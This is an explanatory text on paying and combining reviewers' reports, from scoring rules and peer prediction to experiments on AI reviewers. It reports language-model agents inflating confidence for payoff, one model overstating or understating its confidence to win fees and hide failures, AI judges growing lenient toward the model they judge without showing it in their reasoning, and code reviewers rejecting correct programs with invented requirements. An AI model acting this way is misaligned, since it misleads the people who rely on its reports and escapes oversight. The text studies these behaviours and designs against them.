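An organiser who always wants to take the best action can ask for less information. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result, knowing that the decision maker will follow the recommendation. It shows that the payment can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest only about which action is best and what its expected value is.

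Rewarding any other part of the prediction encourages the expert to recommend actions with predictable results. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to turn out badly. Under the version of the Brier score they use, where higher is better, an expert who predicts honestly expects to score 0.25 for the good action and 1 for the bad one. A security reviewer paid for predicting what happens next could recommend scrapping every new feature, because the result of scrapping a feature is easy to predict.

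The payments that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's success. Suppose each share pays the project's final value, and the decision maker offers ten shares priced at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. An expert who expects the project to be worth 6.5 buys the six cheapest. The purchase reveals the expert's estimate, and owning the shares gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action.

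A software company could use this method to find out whether to delay a release, but not how likely each level of severity is. If the reviewer has a separate reason to want the delay, a small shareholding may not outweigh that reason.

### Paying reviewers when nobody will ever know

Some judgements, such as whether a comment is offensive, have no later event to check them against. For these, peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays reviewers according to how their reports compare with other reviewers' reports on the same item. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) defines the aim of peer prediction as making honesty each reviewer's best choice as long as the others are honest.

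Paying reviewers simply for agreeing with each other doesn't make honest ratings worthwhile. Suppose 10% of program changes are dangerous, and two reviewers each run a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. A reviewer whose test is positive should expect the colleague's test to be positive only 38% of the time, because most changes are harmless. A reviewer paid only for agreement therefore does better to hide the positive result and report "harmless".

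Miller and colleagues use a proper scoring rule, with the organiser treating each report as a forecast of the colleague's report. In the example, a report of "dangerous" becomes a forecast that the colleague has a 38% chance of saying "dangerous", and a report of "harmless" becomes a forecast of 22%. A reviewer with a positive test believes the 38% forecast, so an honest report earns the highest expected score. But to convert reports into forecasts, the organiser has to know how common dangerous changes are and how accurate the tests are.

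*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways around this requirement. Prelec's method, published in 2004, also asks reviewers what they expect others to say. The alternative is to use reports on many similar items. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) did this for judgements with two possible answers. One version of their payment works as follows:

1. Pay 1 if the two reviewers agree about the same change.
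2. Deduct 1 if the first reviewer's report on a second change matches the colleague's report on a third.

Reports on different changes can match only by chance or habit, so the deduction removes the reward for always giving the popular answer.

| What both reviewers do | Average pay for simple agreement | Average pay after the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Report their test results | 0.68 | 0.065 |
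| Always report "harmless" | 1.00 | 0 |
| Answer at random | 0.50 | 0 |

If both reviewers always report "harmless", neither can gain by doing anything else, so this is an equilibrium, though an uninformative one. When reviewers are paid simply for agreeing, it is also the most profitable arrangement, and they can reach it without reading any code. After the deduction it is still an equilibrium, but it pays less than honesty. Reviewers who both swapped the two labels would earn only as much as honest ones, and they would have to coordinate to do it.

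Severity ratings usually have more than two levels. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to such ratings with a rule called Correlated Agreement. The rule counts two ratings as a match if honest reviewers give that pair to the same item more often than chance would. The paper proves that no other set of strategies pays more in equilibrium than honesty, and that any strategy that ignores the evidence pays less.

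That guarantee leaves room for severity inflation. Suppose reviewers often disagree about whether a flaw is high or critical, but seldom confuse either with low or medium. The rule then counts high and critical as a match for each other and treats them identically, so a reviewer can call every high flaw critical without losing anything. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states that this can't happen if no two levels have the same pattern of matches. Adjacent levels are the most likely to share a pattern, and they are also the levels a reviewer is most likely to exaggerate between.

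Peer prediction has the same weakness as the Brier score when reviewers care about the decision. In the example with two tests, a reviewer whose test is negative loses only about 0.09 by reporting "dangerous", so lying is profitable if a block is worth more than that to the reviewer. Riley (2015) studied related decision rules that use people's predictions of others' opinions to detect when a biased majority is wrong. He finds that when people want to push the decision towards their own opinion, no such rule that removes their incentive to lie and meets the same symmetry conditions as majority vote can be more accurate than majority vote.

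These payments also reward shared mistakes. The language models that overrated most low-severity bug reports did so for similar reasons, and two of them would earn money by agreeing on the same wrong answer. A reviewer who noticed the mistake would be paid less than one who repeated it.

### Why a prize for the best reviewer brings exaggeration back

Organisers often prefer one large prize to many small payments because it attracts more publicity and is easier to administer. But when only the highest score wins, a proper scoring rule no longer makes honest reporting the best strategy. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards zero or one.

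In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. If the first instead reports anything above 90%, they win whenever the event happens, so they expect to win 80% of the time.

Real contestants reason this way. The data science company Kaggle runs an annual contest to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told the company that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

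*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that forecasters can still gain from misreporting when a contest covers many events, contrary to what many people have assumed, although the best forecaster may gain by understating their confidence instead of exaggerating it. Suppose an expert knows that each of 32 flaws has a 90% chance of being serious, while the other contestants know nothing and report 50% for all of them. If the expert honestly reports 90%, the others win if at least 10 of the flaws turn out to be harmless. If the expert reports 70%, the others need at least 13 harmless flaws, so the expert is more likely to win by understating.

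The expert therefore does better to understate every probability by 20 points. The gain is tiny here, because an honest expert would lose only about once in 1,200 contests, but the distortion is large. Monroe and colleagues compare this to sports, where the leading team slows the game down and the losing team takes wild shots. They also find that two contestants will be nearly honest if both think they can win and each is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and about the outcomes.

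Exaggeration can sometimes help the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl and others in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. But better methods of combining forecasts usually outperform simple averages, and they can make use of honest reports.

The simplest repair is to pay everyone according to their score. If there must be a single prize, the organiser has to award it partly by chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element can give forecasters strict reasons to be honest. Their solution builds on Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), who proposed in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* to pay each forecaster the difference between their own score and the others' average. Witkowski and colleagues turn that difference into a chance of winning:

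chance of winning = 1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n

With scores between 0 and 1, these chances are never negative and always add up to 1. A forecaster's report doesn't affect other people's scores, so forecasters have the best chance of winning when they maximise their own expected score. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time by honestly reporting 80% and 49.4% by reporting 95%.

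But a lottery often rewards the wrong person. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so on a panel of ten, even a perfect reviewer facing nine hopeless ones would win only 20% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

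This version guarantees honesty only if learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. That might be true of thirty flaws in unrelated programs, but it wouldn't be true of thirty flaws by the same careless programmer, because discovering that one was serious would make the rest look more dangerous.

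## Do AI reviewers change their ratings when they know what follows?

In experiments to date, AI agents change what they report when told how the report will affect them. The clearest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who also designed the payments for AI agents described in the previous section. They gave language models a reason to exaggerate and compared their reports with what the same models reported without it.

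### Six agents and two places

In the main experiment, six agents searched the web for documents that would help answer each of 200 questions. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B and two on Qwen3-4B, both small models with downloadable weights, and two ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model. Each agent estimated the chance that its contribution was relevant, and the platform used the two contributions with the highest estimates.

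Zhou and colleagues held each agent's contribution, evidence and first estimate fixed, then asked the same model for a final figure under three sets of publicly stated terms. Under the neutral terms, the agent reported again. Under the second set, it received a benefit if it placed in the top two. The third set added a payment for accuracy based on the Brier score. The agents had no calculator. Each set of terms produced 1,200 reports.

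| Terms | Average change from the neutral report | Average distance from the frozen estimate | Agents below the cut-off that rose above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.185 | 0% |
| Benefit for selection | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Benefit for selection and Brier payment | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

The neutral terms control for the effect of asking again, which alone moved reports by 0.185 on average, upward or downward. A before-and-after comparison without this control would have attributed that ordinary variation to the payoff. The further rise of 0.218 is a response to the payoff, because the evidence and the first estimate stayed the same.

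The last column covers only the agents whose first estimate fell below the cut-off. Nearly all of them then reported an estimate high enough to pass it. But the platform still had only two places, so when everyone raises their estimates, the cut-off rises too and most of the exaggeration achieves nothing.

The Brier payment reduced the exaggeration more than theory predicts. In the published settings, selection is worth 1 and the score has a weight of 1. Under the threshold condition in the previous section, almost any agent that could win a place therefore gains by overstating, because the overstatement it needs is less than 1. Yet about half of the agents below the cut-off stayed below it. They may have misjudged the trade-off, or taken the accuracy payment as a sign that the platform wanted honest figures.

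In a second experiment, the agents saw the competing reports and could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of every report they might submit. The tool didn't recommend a report, and the model still chose which one to submit. Under the Brier payment, 75.3% now crossed the cut-off. Knowing more about the payoffs and the competition seems to have made the agents more strategic.

These agents may have treated the description of a payoff as an instruction to earn as much as possible, rather than wanting the payoff themselves. Either motive harms the platform, but the result may extend less far if the agents were only following instructions. Such agents might report honestly in a system that never mentions a payoff, even if being selected gives them more influence.

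To measure the harm, Zhou and colleagues replaced the models' choices with software that always picked the most profitable report. They then scored how well the top five selected documents answered the question, on a scale from 0 to 1. Honest estimates gave a score of 0.453. With only the selection benefit, the score fell to 0.274, and adding the Brier payment raised it only to 0.328.

In the same simulation, the agents with the most accurate estimates had to exaggerate most. Under the Brier payment, the software moved DeepSeek's reports by 0.668 on average and those of the two Qwen models by about 0.2. DeepSeek's first estimates had a mean squared error of 0.138, while the Qwen models' errors exceeded 0.5, twice the error from always answering 50%. DeepSeek's modest estimates were apparently far below those of its overconfident rivals, so the software had to raise them more. Miscalibration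 in some reviewers can therefore give others a reason to exaggerate. Zhou and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean one family of models is more strategic than another.

### What each part of the payment does

The full mechanism of Zhou and colleagues, which they call audited pivot scoring, pays each agent

payment = −B − C + (z/ε) × (V + η × S)

- B is the agent's benefit from selection. Subtracting it is the compensation described earlier.
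- C is the pivot charge. The platform works out the best selection it could have made without this agent, values it using the other agents' reports, and subtracts what those agents' contributions are worth in the actual selection. The agent pays the difference.
- V is the credit for the agent's own contribution. If a check finds the contribution relevant, the agent receives the value of its place in the ranking. First place is worth 1 and second place about 0.63. An irrelevant or unselected contribution earns no credit.
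- S is the Brier score, and η is its weight.
- z is 1 if the platform checks the contribution and 0 if it doesn't, while ε is the chance of a check. The experiments used a chance of 30%. Dividing by ε is the correction for rare checks described in the previous section.

With both the pivot charge and the credit, an agent gains from selection only if it believes its contribution is better than the one it displaces.

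The table below shows the full payment for the previous section's example, in which three agents with beliefs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 compete for two places and the third agent considers reporting 0.75. The figures now account for second place being worth only 0.63.

| Part of the third agent's expected payoff | Reports 0.60, not selected | Reports 0.75, takes second place |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection | 0 | +1.0000 |
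| Compensation | 0 | −1.0000 |
| Pivot charge (0.63 × 0.7) | 0 | −0.4410 |
| Credit for its own contribution (0.63 × 0.6) | 0 | +0.3780 |
| Brier score | +0.7600 | +0.7375 |
| Total | 0.7600 | 0.6745 |

With the Brier payment alone, the agent's payoff would be 0.76 for reporting honestly and 1.7375 for exaggerating, so it would exaggerate. Under plain compensation, exaggerating lowers its payoff by 0.0225. With the pivot charge and the credit, the loss is 0.0855, nearly four times as large.

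The Brier score is still necessary because, without it, every report that leads to the same selection earns the same reward. In one of the simulated cases, an agent whose belief was 0.165 could report anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without reducing its reward. The platform would choose the right contributions but learn little about how good they were.

### Plain compensation or the full mechanism?

Plain compensation uses only the B and S terms, with the same random checks. In theory, honest reporting is the best strategy under both versions, and both produced perfectly honest reports when software calculated the best report exactly. Their results differed when language models made the final choice with the help of the payoff tool.

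| Result with the payoff tool | Brier payment only | Plain compensation | Full mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the frozen estimate | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents below the cut-off that rose above it | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Questions with exactly the selection that honest reports would give | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |

The agents followed plain compensation more easily than the full mechanism. They chose a report with the highest expected payoff 93.7% of the time under plain compensation and 86.7% under the full mechanism.

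The full mechanism's advantage is that it tolerates errors better. When Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the calculated payoffs, the selection changed in 18.6% of cases under plain compensation and 11.2% under the full mechanism. When the platform misestimated the benefit of selection by 5%, the full mechanism still produced the honest selection 46.5% of the time, compared with about 15% for plain compensation. Giving the Brier score eight times the weight would close most of the gap in the test with random errors, but it would also make the score payments eight times as large and multiply the variance that the checks add to them by 64.

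A platform therefore loses little by choosing the simpler payment if it knows exactly what selection is worth and its agents can calculate. Both versions of the payment are erratic when checks are rare. With a 10% chance of checking each contribution, more than half of all rounds contain no check.

No agent in this experiment faced compensation without the tool, so it doesn't show whether a model that only reads the rules would become honest. Zhou and colleagues also leave out collusion and benefits that the platform doesn't control. The agents reported the chance that a document was relevant, which has a definite answer. Severity ratings are usually vaguer, so AI reviewers might distort them more readily, as students did with the handwriting ratings in the envelope experiment.

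### An agent that knows it will probably fail

In a second test, from *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a language model its true chance of completing each task, which removed any doubt about what it believed. The model then sent a user a high or low confidence report. The user could delegate the task for a fee or do it herself at greater cost. The model earned the fee whenever she delegated, even if it failed.

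The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it was told it would probably fail. Miscalibration can't explain this, because the experimenters had supplied the odds. The exaggeration continued on real tasks, where the model had to estimate its own accuracy.

This game has one agent and one user, so it needs no combination rule, but the user's decision works like a threshold because the user delegates only after a high report. Concern for its reputation restrains the agent, since it may lose the next job if it fails after a high report.

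Arghal and colleagues prove that reputation can't make the agent fully honest in a two-round game. If the user believed that the agent always told the truth, she would blame bad luck whenever it reported high confidence and then failed. The agent could then overstate its confidence without damaging its reputation, so her belief would be wrong. In the model, an agent that expects to fail may also understate its confidence so that the user does the task herself and never sees the failure.

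The language model exaggerated in nearly every situation, but where the theory predicts bluffing every time, it exaggerated less than predicted. It underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how secure its own reputation was. In several of the experiments described earlier, people also exaggerated less than a purely selfish strategy required.

Arghal and colleagues estimate that this reporting destroys 68% of what the user could have gained by delegating. They attribute 71% of that loss to information missing from the reports, so even a user who understands exactly how the agent exaggerates can recover only the other 29%. Ratings that bunch at a cut-off lose information in the same way.

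### Judges that learn what will happen to the model they judge

In both these experiments, the agent itself stood to gain. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges no payoff but told them how their verdicts would affect the model under review. The judges became more lenient on average.

The researchers collected 1,520 answers to questions from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and a general quality benchmark, MT-Bench. Some answers were clearly safe, some were refusals and some were openly harmful. The rest had subtler flaws. One, for example, described what happens when bleach mixes with ammonia but left out the safety warnings.

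Three judges labelled every answer safe or unsafe: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. All three are older models with downloadable weights, and the last writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each judge worked under four sets of instructions, for 18,240 judgements in all. One set mentioned no consequences. Each of the others stated a different one: that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users.

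The largest change on the two safety benchmarks came from DeepSeek-R1. It rated 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench answers unsafe under neutral instructions, but 23.3% when high scores would lead to wide deployment, a drop of 9.8 percentage points.

The judges were more lenient on average when warned of consequences, but the effect depended heavily on the material. Across the two safety benchmarks, the published tables contain 72 comparisons with the neutral instructions. The share of answers called unsafe fell in 46, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The average drop was about 2.7 points on HarmBench but only half a point on WildGuard, where the Qwen judge became slightly stricter under two of the three warnings. MT-Bench shows larger changes in both directions. The share of flawed answers that DeepSeek-V3 called unsafe fell by 12.5 points when deployment was at stake, but the share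 of refusals it called unsafe rose by 11.3 points when removal was at stake.

Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of millions of users to make judges stricter, and they call the opposite result a paradox. They suggest that training has made the models avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. A simpler reading is that the judge favours the model under review. Leniency helps that model avoid retraining or removal and get deployed, so all three warnings would make the judge more lenient.

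We can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right. The warnings added several words about safety monitoring and audits to a very short instruction, and no condition added text of the same length that didn't mention consequences, so some of the change may come from the extra text. The experimenters also had no separate record of what the judges believed, so the warnings may have changed the judges' opinions and not just their reports. The judges also scored each answer from 1 to 5, but the analysis covers only the safe and unsafe verdicts.

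Gupta and colleagues searched the DeepSeek-R1 model's reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and report finding none in 4,560 judgements. If that is right, a supervisor who reads a judge's reasoning wouldn't notice the bias. But the search relied on a list of keywords, including ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence". Those words would probably turn up occasionally in thousands of passages about chemicals and crime, so with a count of exactly zero, the search may not have worked. It also covered only one of the three judges.

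### Over-flagging without a reward

AI reviewers often report too many problems even when offered no reward for it. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct program and one faulty one. The models had to decide whether each program met its written requirements without running the code.

The models rejected many correct programs, and usually rejected more when they also had to explain a rejection and propose a fix. The figures below are for HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

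| Model | Correct programs rejected, yes or no answer only | Correct programs rejected, explanation and fix required |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% |

The models rejected programs more often with the longer prompt, even though it asked for an explanation and a fix only if they answered no. If they had been saving effort, they would have answered yes more often. Jin and Chen suggest that asking for corrections pushes models towards finding fault. About half of the explanations for wrongly rejecting a program made a broad claim of faulty logic, often without an example that would prove it. Another 14% invented a requirement. Asking only for an explanation had less consistent effects, and Mistral's false rejections fell.

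The stricter prompt did catch more bugs. GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the faulty HumanEval programs when it gave only an answer and none when it had to propose fixes. Whether that improvement is worth nearly three times as many false rejections depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 AI evaluators at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and schoolchildren. Each evaluator looks for one kind of failure, such as flattery or a factual error. On 2,482 artificial test cases, the evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%.

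The evaluators raised a false alarm in roughly one check out of thirteen, not 99.4% of the time. But all 21 checked every case, for a total of about 52,000 checks, and real failures were so rare that false alarms far outnumbered them. A second model also re-examined 140,000 flags from live use and rejected 94% of them.

Rohlfs and colleagues then rewrote the criteria to cover only clear and serious failures, chose the best model for each evaluator, and often required several runs of the same model to agree before a flag counted. The evaluators now raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct. The team had tuned the evaluators on the same test cases, so the improvement may be smaller on other cases. It also didn't test the three changes separately, and requiring agreement reduces flags even if each run is as harsh as before.

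AI reviewers can all agree and still be wrong. In *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), ten agents reviewed a suspected flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by sending altered copies and watching how the software responded. All ten agents confirmed it, and it received a severity score of 5.9. Another agent then compiled the library and ran three test cases, which showed that the flaw did not exist because the responses the attacker needed to tell apart were identical.

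All the reviewers had made the same mistaken assumption about how the library handles altered messages. More than 80 agents took part in that search for flaws, but more agents making the same mistake add little evidence. Shared mistakes can also lead reviewers to understate flaws. In Little CMS, the library whose maintainer planted the misleading comment, a group of agents unanimously dismissed a flaw that turned out to be real.

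Agarwal also reports that agents told to challenge each finding lowered its severity score in eight of nine cases. The original reviewers may have overstated severity because their job was to find faults, or the challengers may have understated it because their job was to refute the findings. The changes alone don't show which scores were closer to the truth.

*What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) comes closer to testing severity labels directly. It compares AI reviews of 48 conference papers with the official record, including the final judgement of the senior reviewer in charge of each paper. On accepted papers, most of the AI systems treated 25% to 55% of their own concerns as serious enough to decide the outcome, while the official record contains no such concerns for those papers. The systems had also read the final versions, in which the authors had already fixed many of the problems.

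The exact percentages are uncertain because most of the systems didn't label severity, so Jin used a language model to infer it from the wording of the reviews. Also, an accepted paper has no decisive concern by definition, although conferences sometimes accept papers with serious flaws. The finding that the systems gave accepted and rejected papers similar mixes of severity is more robust. A label that barely depends on the quality of the work can't help an author decide what to fix first.

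Models also differ in strictness and show inflated confidence when no reward is stated. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions and scored one another's answers. Some judged much more harshly than others, and most scored their own answers higher than their peers did. Adjusting for strictness moved no model by more than two places in the ranking. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents' confidence rose during debate by about 5.5 points when the group ended up right and 10.5 points when it ended up wrong. Rising confidence during a discussion is therefore not a sign of strategy.

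### How training can act as a hidden rule

A model can learn to over-flag during training, even if nobody mentions a reward when it later reviews. Developers reward some outputs and not others, and the model learns to produce more of the rewarded kind. The reward formula then affects its ratings as a known combination rule would, except that the model learned its response during training.

Suppose developers train an AI critic by giving it 1 point for each real fault it flags and deducting c points for each false alarm. Silence earns nothing. If the critic thinks a fault is real with probability p, a flag earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so flagging pays whenever

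p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a false alarm equals the reward for finding a real fault, the critic should flag anything that is more likely real than not. If the penalty is only a quarter of the reward, it should flag anything with more than a 20% chance of being real. Four out of five flags right at that threshold would be false. A critic trained with the smaller penalty may keep using the 20% threshold in a workplace where each false alarm wastes an engineer's afternoon.

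Severity labels can become exaggerated in the same way. Suppose a critic earns eight times as much reward for a critical finding as for a low-severity one, and the developers check only whether the fault exists. The critic then earns the most by calling every fault critical. To remove that incentive, the developers have to make the reward depend on whether the label was right.

Developers often have people choose the better of two outputs instead of counting faults. This is top-K selection with K = 1. If a critique with more alarming findings looks more thorough, it will win more comparisons, and training will favour alarming critiques even if nobody intended to reward them. Arghal and colleagues make a similar point about confidence. A model's tendency to seek engagement need not be malicious or deliberate, because tuning on human feedback can produce manipulative or flattering behaviour.

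*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) describes an early example, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. People inserted bugs into programs and compared critiques, and the model learned to write the kind they preferred. It caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported more problems that didn't exist. The team could trade bugs caught against false reports by adjusting a setting that favoured critiques with more findings. The result is consistent with a learned habit of finding fault, but it doesn't prove that the reward caused the false reports, since language models invent things in other tasks too.

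Training on inserted bugs can also make a critic flag too often simply because it is miscalibrated. Suppose a critic catches 90% of bugs and wrongly flags 10% of sound programs. If half the programs in training contain a bug, 90% of its flags are correct. If only 1% of the programs it reviews after training contain one, about 8% of its flags are correct. The critic is equally skilled in both cases and has no incentive to exaggerate, but it is calibrated to a much higher bug rate than the one in the programs it later reviews.

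Training can also make a model more lenient. A model that learned to please people may avoid harsh verdicts, and Gupta and colleagues give a similar explanation for their lenient judges. Training therefore explains very little unless we specify which outputs it rewarded.

### Telling strategy from habit and error

Strategy, a trained habit and a plain mistake can all produce the same inflated rating, but they respond differently to experiments.

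| Cause | New stated rule, same model and evidence | New training reward, same neutral prompt | Better evidence or a clearer definition of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a known rule | Ratings change | Little change | The incentive to exaggerate remains |
| Habit from training | Little change | Ratings change | Some of the habit may remain |
| Honest mistake | Little change | Little change, unless training also improves skill | Ratings become more accurate |

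Zhou and colleagues carried out the first of these tests for confidence reports, varying the payoffs instead of the combination rules. The test in the middle column would involve training two copies of one model with different penalties for false alarms. If the copy with the lower penalty flagged more problems under the same neutral instructions, and both copies had seen the same share of faulty programs, the difference in reward would be the likely cause.

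A sharper test of strategy would check which way the reviewer exaggerates. Suppose an AI reviewer on a panel of five believes a bug rates 6, wants the final score to be 6, and knows that the panel averages its ratings. If the other four ratings average 5, it can get that score by reporting 10. If they average 7, it has to report 2. A reviewer with a habit of severity would go above 6 in both cases, while one that defers to its colleagues would move towards 5 in the first case and 7 in the second. Only a strategic reviewer would go above 6 in the first case and below 6 in the second. If the panel then switched to the median, the strategic reviewer would have no reason to exaggerate.

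None of the experiments described here combines a severity scale, a fixed record of the reviewer's belief and a choice between combination rules. A test that combines them should include neutral instructions as long as the ones that explain the rule, to avoid the problem in the study of lenient judges. It should also vary how the instructions describe the reviewer's goal. If an AI reviewer exaggerates only when told to get its preferred score, it is following instructions, and a designer could prevent much of the exaggeration by giving it a different goal.

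## Does it help to discount reports, hide the rule or audit reviewers?

An organiser who expects a reviewer to exaggerate by two points can subtract two, but a reviewer who expects this correction may add four instead. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because the reviewer can say anything without penalty.

### What survives discounting

The standard model comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An expert who knows the truth sends a report to a decision-maker, who then acts. Both know that the expert wants a result a fixed amount higher than the decision-maker's ideal.

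Suppose a problem's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The manager wants the final score to match the severity, and the reviewer wants it to be one point higher. Exact reports can't work, because a reviewer who saw a 4 would report 5 if the manager believed the reports and 6 if the manager subtracted one point from them.

Reviewers can be honest when they report less precisely. Suppose the reviewer says only whether the severity is below or above 3, and the manager then picks the middle of that range, 1.5 or 6.5. A reviewer who sees exactly 3 wants a score of 4, which is halfway between 1.5 and 6.5, so they have no preference between them. Anyone who sees less than 3 prefers 1.5, and anyone who sees more prefers 6.5, so nobody gains by lying.

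The larger the bias, the fewer levels an honest report can distinguish. The last column gives the manager's typical error (the square root of the average squared error).

| Reviewer's bias | Most levels possible | Dividing lines | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.3 and 4.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 2.5 or more | 1 | None | 2.9 |

The top level is always the widest, so the manager learns least about the most serious problems.

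The manager would do better to accept the reviewer's number without correction. The reviewer would then report one point too high, so the error would be one point instead of 1.8. But a manager who receives a 5 knows that the truth is 4 and will be tempted to use 4 instead. Once the reviewer expects that, the arrangement no longer works. Accepting a small, known bias therefore works only if the manager can make a binding promise not to correct the reports.

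### Inflated language

Ratings can also all rise without misleading an informed reader. *Credulity, Lies, and Costly Talk* (2007), by Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani, shows this in a model with either a penalty for lying or some readers who believe whatever they are told.

Suppose a quarter of readers take ratings literally and the rest correct for exaggeration. A reviewer who wants scores to be one point too high will then add four points. The readers who correct for exaggeration subtract all four, so their score is one point below what the reviewer wants, while the literal readers' score is three points above it. Three times as many readers correct as don't, so these errors balance, and the reviewer gains nothing by adding more or less than four points.

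In general, the reviewer inflates a rating by their bias divided by the share of credulous readers. If the bias were one point and only one reader in ten were credulous, the reviewer would add ten points. Educating readers therefore makes the ratings more exaggerated, although they mislead fewer people.

Readers who know how much reviewers inflate their ratings can work out the exact severity, but only if the scale has no ceiling. On a scale that stops at 10, adding four points would give every problem above 6 the same rating. Inflation also penalises honest newcomers, because informed readers will take their 6 for a 2.

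Vespa and Wilson, in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, studied in the laboratory how people discount conflicting advice. Two experts knew the right answer on two issues, and the decision-maker knew each expert's bias. Most experts exaggerated in the direction of their own interest. When their biases pointed in opposite directions, decision-makers typically averaged the two recommendations, giving more weight to the less biased expert. When the biases pointed the same way, many took the recommendation that seemed less exaggerated and corrected it by a fixed amount.

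Decision-makers did best when each expert was biased on only one issue, because they could follow each expert's advice on the other issue. Just under a quarter of their choices were then exactly right, with 129,600 possible answers for each choice. When both experts were biased on both issues, decision-makers could have worked out the truth by comparing recommendations across issues, but they treated the issues separately and learned less. An organiser may therefore do better to give each question to a reviewer with no stake in the answer than to rely on readers to correct for the biases.

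### Judging severity again

In these models, the reader sees only the reports. A reader who can also examine the problem doesn't have to guess how much a label exaggerates its severity. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company uses a system that works this way.

When an engineer proposes a change to a program, up to seven specialist AI reviewers check it for problems in areas such as security, performance and documentation. They label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. A coordinator, which runs on a more capable model, then removes duplicates, drops speculative findings and reassesses the severity of the rest. If it is unsure about a finding, it reads the source code.

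The coordinator then follows a fixed rubric, under which a single critical finding blocks the change but a single warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't. If the specialists' labels went straight into this rubric, one specialist could block a change by calling a warning critical. In Cloudflare's system, the coordinator must also judge the finding critical.

Cloudflare doesn't suggest that the specialists exaggerate strategically. Its first attempt used one general prompt and produced many vague suggestions. Each specialist now has a list of things not to flag, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. A fresh judgement can correct an inflated label whatever its cause.

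In the month to 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system reviewed 48,095 proposed changes and produced about 1.2 findings per review. Engineers overrode it on 0.6% of changes. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because engineers have nothing to override on most changes, and an engineer whose change is wrongly blocked can also rewrite the code or argue with the coordinator. A better measure would be how often the coordinator correctly changed a label, which Cloudflare doesn't report.

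Judging everything twice is expensive. The most capable models, which Cloudflare reserves for the coordinator, account for about 52% of the system's costs. The coordinator can also make the same mistakes as the specialists, since several of the models come from the same families. And a developer in a hurry can easily dismiss a serious problem, because the system treats a finding as resolved if the developer replies "won't fix".

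### Hiding the rule

Reviewers can still have a reason to exaggerate when the combination rule is hidden. In the running example, five reviewers believe the severity is 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6. Suppose one who believes 6 expects the others to be honest but doesn't know whether the panel uses the mean or the median. Reporting 10 would raise the mean from 5.2 to 6.0, which this reviewer thinks is the right score, and leave the median at 5. Exaggerating might help and wouldn't hurt, so the reviewer may as well try it.

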